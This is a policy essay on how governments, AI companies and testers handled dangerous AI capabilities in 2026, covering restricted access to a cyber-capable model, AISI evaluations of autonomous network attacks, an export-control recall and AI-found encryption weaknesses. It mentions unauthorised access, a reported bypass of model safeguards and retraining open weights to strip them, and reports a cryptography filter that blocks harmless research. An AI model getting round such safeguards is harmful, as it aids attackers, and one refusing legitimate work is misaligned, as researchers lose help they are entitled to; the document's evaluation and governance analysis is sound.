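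Anthropic first gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could also reach the model through cloud companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, admitted only organisations on an allow-list and gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

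This was restricted access, which American officials could not organise for the bird flu papers. Restricting access is easier with a model. A health ministry that received the full H5N1 manuscript could have copied it, but Anthropic's partners never held the model. They sent their questions to computers that the company or its cloud providers controlled. The supplier can see what users do and can close an account.

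Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a few unauthorised users in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. At the invented leak rate used for the processor flaws, 0.5% a month for each organisation, 50 organisations would have had only a 22% chance of a leak in the first month. Closing an account ends this kind of leak, but the users keep whatever they have already found.

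No public body ordered the restriction or had to approve it. Anthropic also decided how much to disclose about the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it published a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and tests, which it had never done before for a model it was not selling. The card helped defenders understand what capabilities to expect, but it also showed every competitor that such a model was possible, an idea hazard that restricting access cannot remove.

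### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, had early access to the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes the institute's task as establishing whether the model was a real advance in cyber capability and where the risk lay. The institute was well placed to do this because it had run the same kinds of test on models since 2023.

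In the first type of test, a model has to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025. The second type simulates a whole attack. One simulation, on a company's network, has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the equipment, so the test showed little about its skill with the equipment itself.

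The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, but did not say whether Anthropic should release the model.

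A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes six successes in ten on the company network and three in ten on the industrial simulation. The rise from three to six on the company network could be luck, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the industrial simulation, which no model had completed before. The model kept the same name, but the April verdict was partly out of date by mid-May, so an arbiter who clears a model for release is clearing only the version tested.

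The institute's forecasts became outdated just as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and the institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

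### Widening the circle

Anthropic soon wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access, but Lowenkron and Anderson reported at the end of April that the White House opposed this. One reported reason was that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve more users without slowing down the government's own work with the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "Compute is not a constraint". If the report was right, the White House was acting at least partly as a customer protecting its own service, which is a poor reason to keep a defensive tool from a hospital or a water company.

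On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, twice as many as the White House had objected to. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the government beforehand, so officials presumably no longer objected. The company still announced the decision as its own. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200. It also noted that Anthropic would not name the new organisations, so outsiders could not check who had been left out.

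By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic admitted that people could not check, report and fix them quickly enough, and that this was now a bigger difficulty than finding them. Each known but unfixed flaw is an information hazard, so a wider release can temporarily increase the number of dangerous secrets in circulation.

Anthropic also said on 2 June that it could not yet offer such a model to everyone, because doing so would require very robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had. Within ten days it had released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with safeguards that block or limit risky requests. Testers had been working on these safeguards for weeks, so perhaps the company had meant only that they were unproven. But nobody outside the company could tell what had changed, and Anthropic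 had a commercial interest in finding its safeguards good enough.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic widened access. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the NSA a leading role, much as Admiral Inman had wanted for cryptography in the 1970s. Officials are to develop a classified procedure for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other agencies, which models count as "covered frontier models".

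The developer may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for publishing an AI model.

Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The length matters because the review comes before the partners get the model, and so may delay their defensive work. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A 30-day review would use up 8% to 16% of that head start, and a 90-day review a quarter to a half.

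The NSA understands attacks on software better than almost anyone and knows who might carry them out. It also uses undisclosed flaws for spying, as the dispute over the Vulnerabilities Equities Process showed, so it has reasons to want these models for itself and to keep them from rivals. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the more basic concern that major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

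Officials completed the framework for these reviews in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Classifying the tests themselves is reasonable because an attacker might learn from them, but that is little reason to keep the procedure and its deadlines secret.

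### A recall by export licence

The government soon went beyond voluntary cooperation. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for all customers.

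This did not legally contradict the executive order, which created no licence requirement but left agencies' existing powers unchanged. A developer who had read on 5 June that there would be no compulsory licensing might still have felt misled a week later.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Bruce Alberts had defended the milk paper in much the same way. Anthropic also pointed to thousands of hours of testing by the US government, AISI and others, in which nobody had found a general method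 of defeating the safeguards.

That account comes from a company with a product to sell. The government may have had evidence it did not share. Outsiders could not judge, because it had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They also could not tell whether the government's own testers had advised the recall.

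The government relented in stages. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some organisations, after the company had worked with officials on the risks (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Users abroad, such as a hospital in Brazil that lost access, would presumably have wanted their interests considered too.

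*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The June letter showed more authority and reach than anything in the earlier cases. The Dutch government could delay one paper by a few weeks while a similar one appeared elsewhere. The Commerce Department took only hours to stop a product with hundreds of millions of users, because it ran on computers that one American company controlled. Since then Anthropic has kept the two model lines separate. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. The public gets Fable with its safeguards, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos.

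### Three institutes and their powers

The American counterpart of AISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three bodies backed by an AI law.

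| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Departmental decision, no statute of its own | Part of a ministry, no statute of its own | Commission decision of 2024; enforces the EU's AI Act |
| Staff | Very few | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
| Access before release | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Mainly documents; no general right to test first |
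| Secret information | Can test in classified settings | Works with GCHQ's defensive arm | Depends on what member states share |
| Power to delay, restrict or recall | None | None | The Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |

The American centre has deeper access to models than its small size would suggest. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can measure what the models can do, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not name the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview was among them.

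CAISSI's official role is to help companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. Its independence has also weakened. In November an Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within weeks, whereas people outside the US government now learn little from the American tests.

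Congress could establish the centre in law. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish or redirect the centre, but wouldn't by itself let the centre stop a release.

The EU's position changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers mostly apply after a model is on the market. Developers must tell the Commission when the computing used to train a model passes a set threshold, but they do not need its permission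 to release the model. A model that a company offers only to American partners is outside the Commission's reach, even if it can find flaws in European software.

California has gone less far. A state law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a model, but it does not let the state block its release.

### Models that anyone can download

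All the controls on Mythos and Fable depend on Anthropic running the model. The company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and shut the model down. An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, where the user can retrain it to ignore its safeguards and no one else sees the requests. If Anthropic had published the parameters of Fable 5.2, it would in effect have published Mythos 5.2 too, since they are the same model. The 12 June letter would have had no effect on copies on thousands of private computers.

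The decision is therefore final, unlike for other models, and a tester has to anticipate everything users may later add. AISI found that Mythos Preview did better the more computing power it used, with no sign of levelling off at the limit of the test. People who download a model can keep giving it more computing power and can connect it to tools that did not exist when the tester examined it.

The strongest argument for open weights, as for open research, is that hospitals, small companies and poorer countries can use the model for defence without waiting for a place on an American allow-list. Researchers can also study it without the developer's permission. This argument is good for a model that adds little to what attackers already have, but much weaker for the first model that can carry out a network attack on its own.

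The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap in skill at cyberattacks is six months, an equivalent of Mythos Preview that anyone could download would have been due in early October 2026, and Anthropic's restriction would have given defenders about half a year. That is useful for urgent repairs but too short for many hospitals and factories to replace old equipment.

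Under Chinese rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The assessment mostly covers content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of privacy. The rules cover services for the public in China and do not require approval for putting a model's parameters online for foreigners. In an advisory framework from 2025, a Chinese standards committee warned about cyber and biological misuse and discussed open models. No Chinese body appears to be responsible for checking open-weight models for the risk of such misuse before release, though officials may give companies private instructions.

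Foreign authorities can do little about this. American export rules do not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its own work from China, and they generally exempt technology that is already public. The US centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, after their release. The European Commission could order a Chinese company to withdraw a model from the EU market. Law-abiding businesses would then stop using it, but copies already downloaded would remain.

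### Whether testers should be able to block a release

Those who want testers only to inform the decision can argue that developers hand over unreleased models, with the safeguards removed, because they trust the testers and get useful results back. If the testers could also stop a product worth billions, a company's lawyers might insist on giving them only what the law requires. Supporters of this view can also argue that the results are a weak basis for a ban, because AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would do against a defended network and its findings changed within five weeks. Some developers also limit a release without being ordered to, as Anthropic did in April.

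Supporters of a power to block releases reply that a voluntary system works best with the developers who need it least. The same weakness limited the NSA's review of cryptography papers, which authors could avoid. The unilateralist's curse also applies when several companies are near the same capability, because the least cautious one can release a model even if the others hold back. Someone has to decide using the same imperfect tests in any case, and without a blocking power the company selling the model makes that decision.

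Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this while objecting to the June order, and such a law would also bind its competitors, but the criteria are sensible. The opponents' best argument is the June order, in which an official used an existing blocking power, gave the company no detailed reasons, and lifted the restriction 18 days later. A testing institute with a veto would face the same political pressure, and the American centre already faces some.

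One way to meet both objections is to separate testing from the decision on release. The institute would test the model and publish what it safely could. A different official would decide by a deadline and give written reasons, and the decision could be appealed to a court that can see secret evidence. Developers would still have some reason to be guarded with the institute, because bad results could lead to a ban. But the testers would not have to defend the ban, and the public could see when the official had gone against their findings.

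A veto over American companies would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a comparable model some months later, and opponents argue that it would mainly punish the more careful developers. If the delay only holds back a product, they are right. The delay is more useful if defenders get the model during those months, as Glasswing's partners did, and if software maintainers can keep up with the flaws it finds.

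## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI, 2026: the NSA, outside cryptographers and the standards agency

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers had to decide whether to release individual discoveries as well as whole models. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Some of Anthropic's findings concerned lattice cryptography, on which the newest encryption standards depend. The company shared these with outside cryptographers for two weeks before publishing them. Other findings concerned older encryption in everyday use. Both companies reported those to the US government, and as of 8 December neither the companies nor the government had publicly named the algorithms.

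### The lattice papers

Most secure connections on the internet start with public-key cryptography, usually RSA or a newer family of methods based on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography. The two main ones, ML-KEM (for agreeing on a secret key) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures), depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their designers chose lattices with a repeating algebraic structure to speed up the calculations, but attackers may be able to exploit that structure.

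Unreleased Claude models did exploit it, but only in theory. The most prominent of the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November describes an attack by quantum computer on certain structured lattices. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of outside experts called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains what the attack achieves.

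For a fixed number of structured blocks, the running time of the attack grows roughly like n^(c log n), where n is the size of each block and c is a constant. This is much slower than exponential growth. If c = 1 and logarithms are to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the running time from 2^64 to 2^81 steps, whereas an exponential running time of 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. Making n larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

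But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, and the attack needs more operations as the number of blocks, k, rises. The simple formula leaves out k and the constants, which make the real attack hopeless. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far more than anyone can perform.

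The other three papers reported reassuring results on unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic had become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards, though it still considered them among the strongest available. NIST had already chosen a backup, HQC, that uses different mathematics.

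Publication was fairly easy to justify because nobody could use the attack, and other researchers needed the papers to find out whether a better version might threaten real systems. An open disclosure in July had been even easier to justify, because the AI-assisted finding concerned HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that nobody yet had to depend on.

### A review group without formal powers

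Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Several recipients belonged to CIRG, which released its assessment on the day the papers appeared. The group's members used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost, which presumably helped them finish the assessment in two weeks.

Academic and industry cryptographers had set up the group themselves. It listed 21 members from universities, research institutions and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, all serving in a personal capacity (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). It offers advice on disclosure, communication with affected parties and planning for encryption failures. It had not explained how it chooses what to review, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. It appears to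 have no such authority, and Anthropic made the release decision.

Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group and had to add that it was independent of his employer. Anthropic also chose who saw the drafts. These ties justify some suspicion, but CIRG's advice does not read like a favour to the company or to lattice specialists, several of whom are members. The group expected the attack to improve. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking today's systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. But it wanted users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods with different mathematical foundations, and design systems in which a method can be replaced quickly. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

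CIRG's reassurance relied partly on Anthropic's word that the company had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which is good evidence only if the search was a serious one. If an outsider puts the chance of a hidden flaw at 10%, and Anthropic's search had a 50% chance of finding such a flaw, then the failed search lowers the outsider's estimate to about 5%. If the search had only a 5% chance of finding it, the estimate falls only to about 9.5%. CIRG seems to have recognised the problem, because it asked AI companies to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each.

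The group's sudden appearance also caused some alarm. On 28 November the *Guardian* had described rumours that AI companies were withholding important findings about cryptography. The next day CIRG's website listed one statement, marked "Forthcoming", and Weis assured readers that he had not meant his post as a hint. Creating a panel to review a secret finding is itself an attention hazard. A permanent panel would avoid this, because no one could infer from its existence that something had just happened.

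### The findings that stayed secret

Axios reported that the companies and the government had been discussing the more serious findings since the summer, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* by Paul Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan. Axios also reported that the companies had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. Possible Chinese theft of the research was a major concern behind the government's response, according to a summary of the Axios report in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026).

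Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of them said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and both said Google's research had nearly stopped in November. Grubbs also cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA wanted further work limited to small teams cooperating with the agency.

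On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA publicly disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). It addressed its advice to the owners of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks. *Feds*, in The Record, describes a joint statement that the NSA issued the same day with CISA and the White House cyber office. Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance that night: Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

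In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

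There is a good case for keeping the methods secret for a while, because defenders already have replacement algorithms but need a long time to install them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the federal government's deadline and 2029 as Google's internal target.

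If adversaries take three years on average to rediscover a weakness, the earlier formula gives an organisation that needs seven months an 82% chance of finishing first, and one that needs four years a 26% chance. Three years may be optimistic, since two American companies found weaknesses, possibly the same ones, within a short period. The formula also leaves out encrypted messages that adversaries are already recording to decrypt later, which the NSA warned about. A new algorithm cannot protect those copies, so keeping the method secret only postpones the harm to them.

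### Conflicting official advice

Within four days, five sets of officials and companies had described the danger in different terms:

| Who and when | On the danger | On what to do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | "A significant threat", counted together with quantum computing | Owners of national security systems should speed up immediately |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office, 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Industry should upgrade quickly |
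| Britain's NCSC, 2 and 3 December | A new and valid discovery, but no immediate threat | "Urgent action" in the headline of its notice, "a measured approach" for most users |
| NIST, 3 December | Confident in the post-quantum standards | Speed up the planned transition "aggressively" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | No immediate threat to the public | Follow the NSA's steps |

These statements are mostly compatible. The NSA was addressing people whose information must stay secret for decades, while the three agencies were describing the present danger to everyone. But the timing made confusion likely, because Anthropic had published an attack on post-quantum cryptography two days before the government urged everyone to adopt it faster. In a report on the NSA advisory, Otto linked it to the lattice papers. On that reading, the government was hurrying people towards standards that had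 just come into question.

The NCSC added to the confusion before helping to clear it up. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported on 2 December the agency's advice that organisations should keep to their existing timetables. That advice was about the lattice papers, but in its own notice on the American warning, the NCSC called for urgent action. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the next day that the secret discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

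NIST issues the civilian standards, so it was the obvious body to explain which were still safe. In its only statement, released late on 3 December, it wrote that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). As Soghoian points out, this seems to refer to the published lattice papers and leave out the secret findings. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption, but did not name any algorithm or say whether the problem involved quantum computing. Soghoian could not find a link to the statement on NIST's home page or news pages.

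### Guesses about the algorithms

Officials would not name the affected algorithms, so experts looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. The agency had told operators to check their systems for methods it does not approve, including most elliptic curves other than two large ones. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, concluded that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and one of the larger curves might be adequate for now. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and officials had mentioned none.

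This inference was clever, but the evidence is ambiguous. Garrett (2026), a security developer, points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family. An algorithm can therefore be missing from its list without being insecure. Garrett still found something slightly odd in what the agency had singled out.

People with better sources did not agree either. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was urgent and that people should assume it affected both RSA and elliptic curves. He then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the advisories. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from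 a source he trusts that somebody had broken P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, but he reminded his readers that cryptographers may use "broken" for an attack that is still too expensive to carry out. On 7 December the *New York Times* identified elliptic curves as an area of concern. Without official confirmation, however, an engineer could not be sure whether RSA was a safe stopgap, as Valsorda thought, or was also affected, as Prince had first suggested.

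Before the question was answered, bitcoin, whose owners prove their ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, fell to its lowest price in two years as investors reacted, Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*. On 3 December, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for nearly 17 years moved 50 bitcoins from each to a newer, more secure type of address. They may have been responding to the warning, but nobody has shown this. Soghoian worries more about a rushed replacement of encryption everywhere, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000. A rushed upgrade costs more and can take down important systems.

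The government could have avoided some of this by naming the algorithms and withholding the method, so that engineers knew what to replace first. The objection is that even a name is an idea hazard, because a hostile group with a capable AI model could stop searching all of cryptography and use its computing power on one kind of curve. That was a serious reason for silence before 2 December. It weakened when the NSA issued guidance from which Valsorda drew his conclusion the same day, and again after the *Times* report, since attackers can read both. Official confirmation would now make attackers only slightly more certain, and would help engineers much more.

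### What the NSA has proposed

The NSA has shared proposals with AI companies that would go well beyond the pause, according to Reuters. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would be the first to see any significant AI-assisted findings on breaking codes, and the companies would limit what their customers can do. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

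In the voluntary scheme that ended the dispute of 1975 to 1982, authors could show the NSA a paper and still publish it if the agency objected. A clearance requirement would apply much earlier, by restricting who may do the research. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or would have to leave the work to American colleagues. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' results and then forbid them to read their own work.

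A first look would also give the NSA early knowledge of weaknesses it could use for spying. Critics see the same conflict of interest in the equities process for software flaws. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them, a question only people with access to secret information can answer. If the NSA did know, it had left the public exposed to them, perhaps for years.

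Around 8 December, Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. Grubbs reports that the ban applies even to security professionals the company has vetted. Customers may still do ordinary encryption work and look for bugs in cryptographic software. Anthropic concedes that its filters may also block harmless work, including the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory.

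Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model, but the share of cryptographers' sessions affected could be much larger. Anthropic has not published how many sessions involve cryptographic research. If it were one in 10,000, a filter that stopped six sessions in 100,000 could block more than half of that research. Grubbs says colleagues are already finding that models refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. A week before the ban, CIRG had asked AI companies to work more closely with cryptographers.

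### Who should control the research

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide how this research proceeds and "who sees what when". He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption something of a special case. On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further and suggested reserving some dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

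Their position has some merit. A company can judge the mathematics of an attack, but it doesn't know which foreign services are recording whose messages, or which military systems will take longest to repair. The NSA knows much more about both. A company also has commercial reasons to announce an impressive result. But Altman's argument is a stronger case for a government role in decisions about particular findings than for a general halt to the search for them.

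Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, argued in *Fortune* that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, but said they were restricting access to their findings and adding safeguards to their models. They also defended their tests, arguing that people come to trust cryptographic systems because they survive repeated attacks. If that is right, people will go on trusting systems during a long pause that nobody has tested with the best available tools.

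In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) makes a historical case for openness. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would have held, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. The example shows that outsiders can catch mistakes made by government experts. It is less useful for deciding when to publish a method for attacking encryption that people still use. Castro wants both open research and responsible disclosure, and a temporary embargo is compatible with that. He disagrees with the NSA mainly about who may look for weaknesses and who hears of them first.

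Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would be a catastrophe for public research. Engineers need AI models now to understand the new weaknesses, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers get none. Some academics would move to Europe and others to AI companies, where their work would in practice be secret. These are predictions, and a narrow, temporary rule might do much less damage. But the NSA has not published its proposals, and Anthropic's ban is already broad enough to cover some harmless work.

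How long a pause could protect anyone depends on foreign competitors. Schneier expects OpenAI's halt to help for a few months, until open models catch up. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead, though the 90-day estimate is for general ability and may not hold for cryptography. A few months might be enough for Anthropic's most critical systems, but not for most governments and hospitals.

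The NSA replied to the criticism on 8 December. It said it works with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied that it wants to slow technological progress. Theft is a real danger, and security clearances might reduce it. But giving the agency a first look would do nothing to prevent theft, and neither would limiting what customers can ask a model. Those measures need a separate justification, which the NSA has not given in public.

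Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, and wants officials to brief cryptographers who are then free to talk. Many researchers distrust the NSA because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so they may discount even good advice from it. Yet the NSA had given the public more useful technical information than NIST. As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

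NIST would be a better messenger, but Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced one of its standards for generating keys, Dual_EC_DRBG, to weaken it. NIST withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 exposed this. Making NIST the public voice would therefore help only if its staff can examine the secret findings themselves and openly disagree with the NSA. NIST's conclusions would be more believable if independent cryptographers could confirm them, which is a good reason to adopt both halves of Soghoian's proposal.

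### Who heard about it abroad

Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels. Whitehouse said that the NCSC had heard about it from its American partner, and that questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". A British official could therefore confirm that the threat was real but not tell British companies which algorithms to replace. Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the same intelligence-sharing alliance and may have received a similar briefing, though this is a guess.

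The organisations involved were mostly American. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and mentioned no other government. All eight companies that endorsed the guidance have their headquarters in the United States. CIRG has members in Europe and Asia, but its published assessment covers only the lattice papers, and any members who knew about the other findings might not be free to say so.

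Banks, hospitals and ministries in other countries use many of the same algorithms. A German or Indian agency without a briefing would have had to base its priorities on NSA advice written for American classified networks, and on bloggers' attempts to interpret it.

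## How the three kinds of institution compare

None of the institutions in the eight cases did well on all six tests. National bodies differ so much that advisory boards, security agencies and AI institutes need separate ratings. Expert groups formed to answer a single question belong to none of the three kinds, so they have their own row.

| | Authority | Technical competence | Threat intelligence | Independence | Speed | Reach |
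|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
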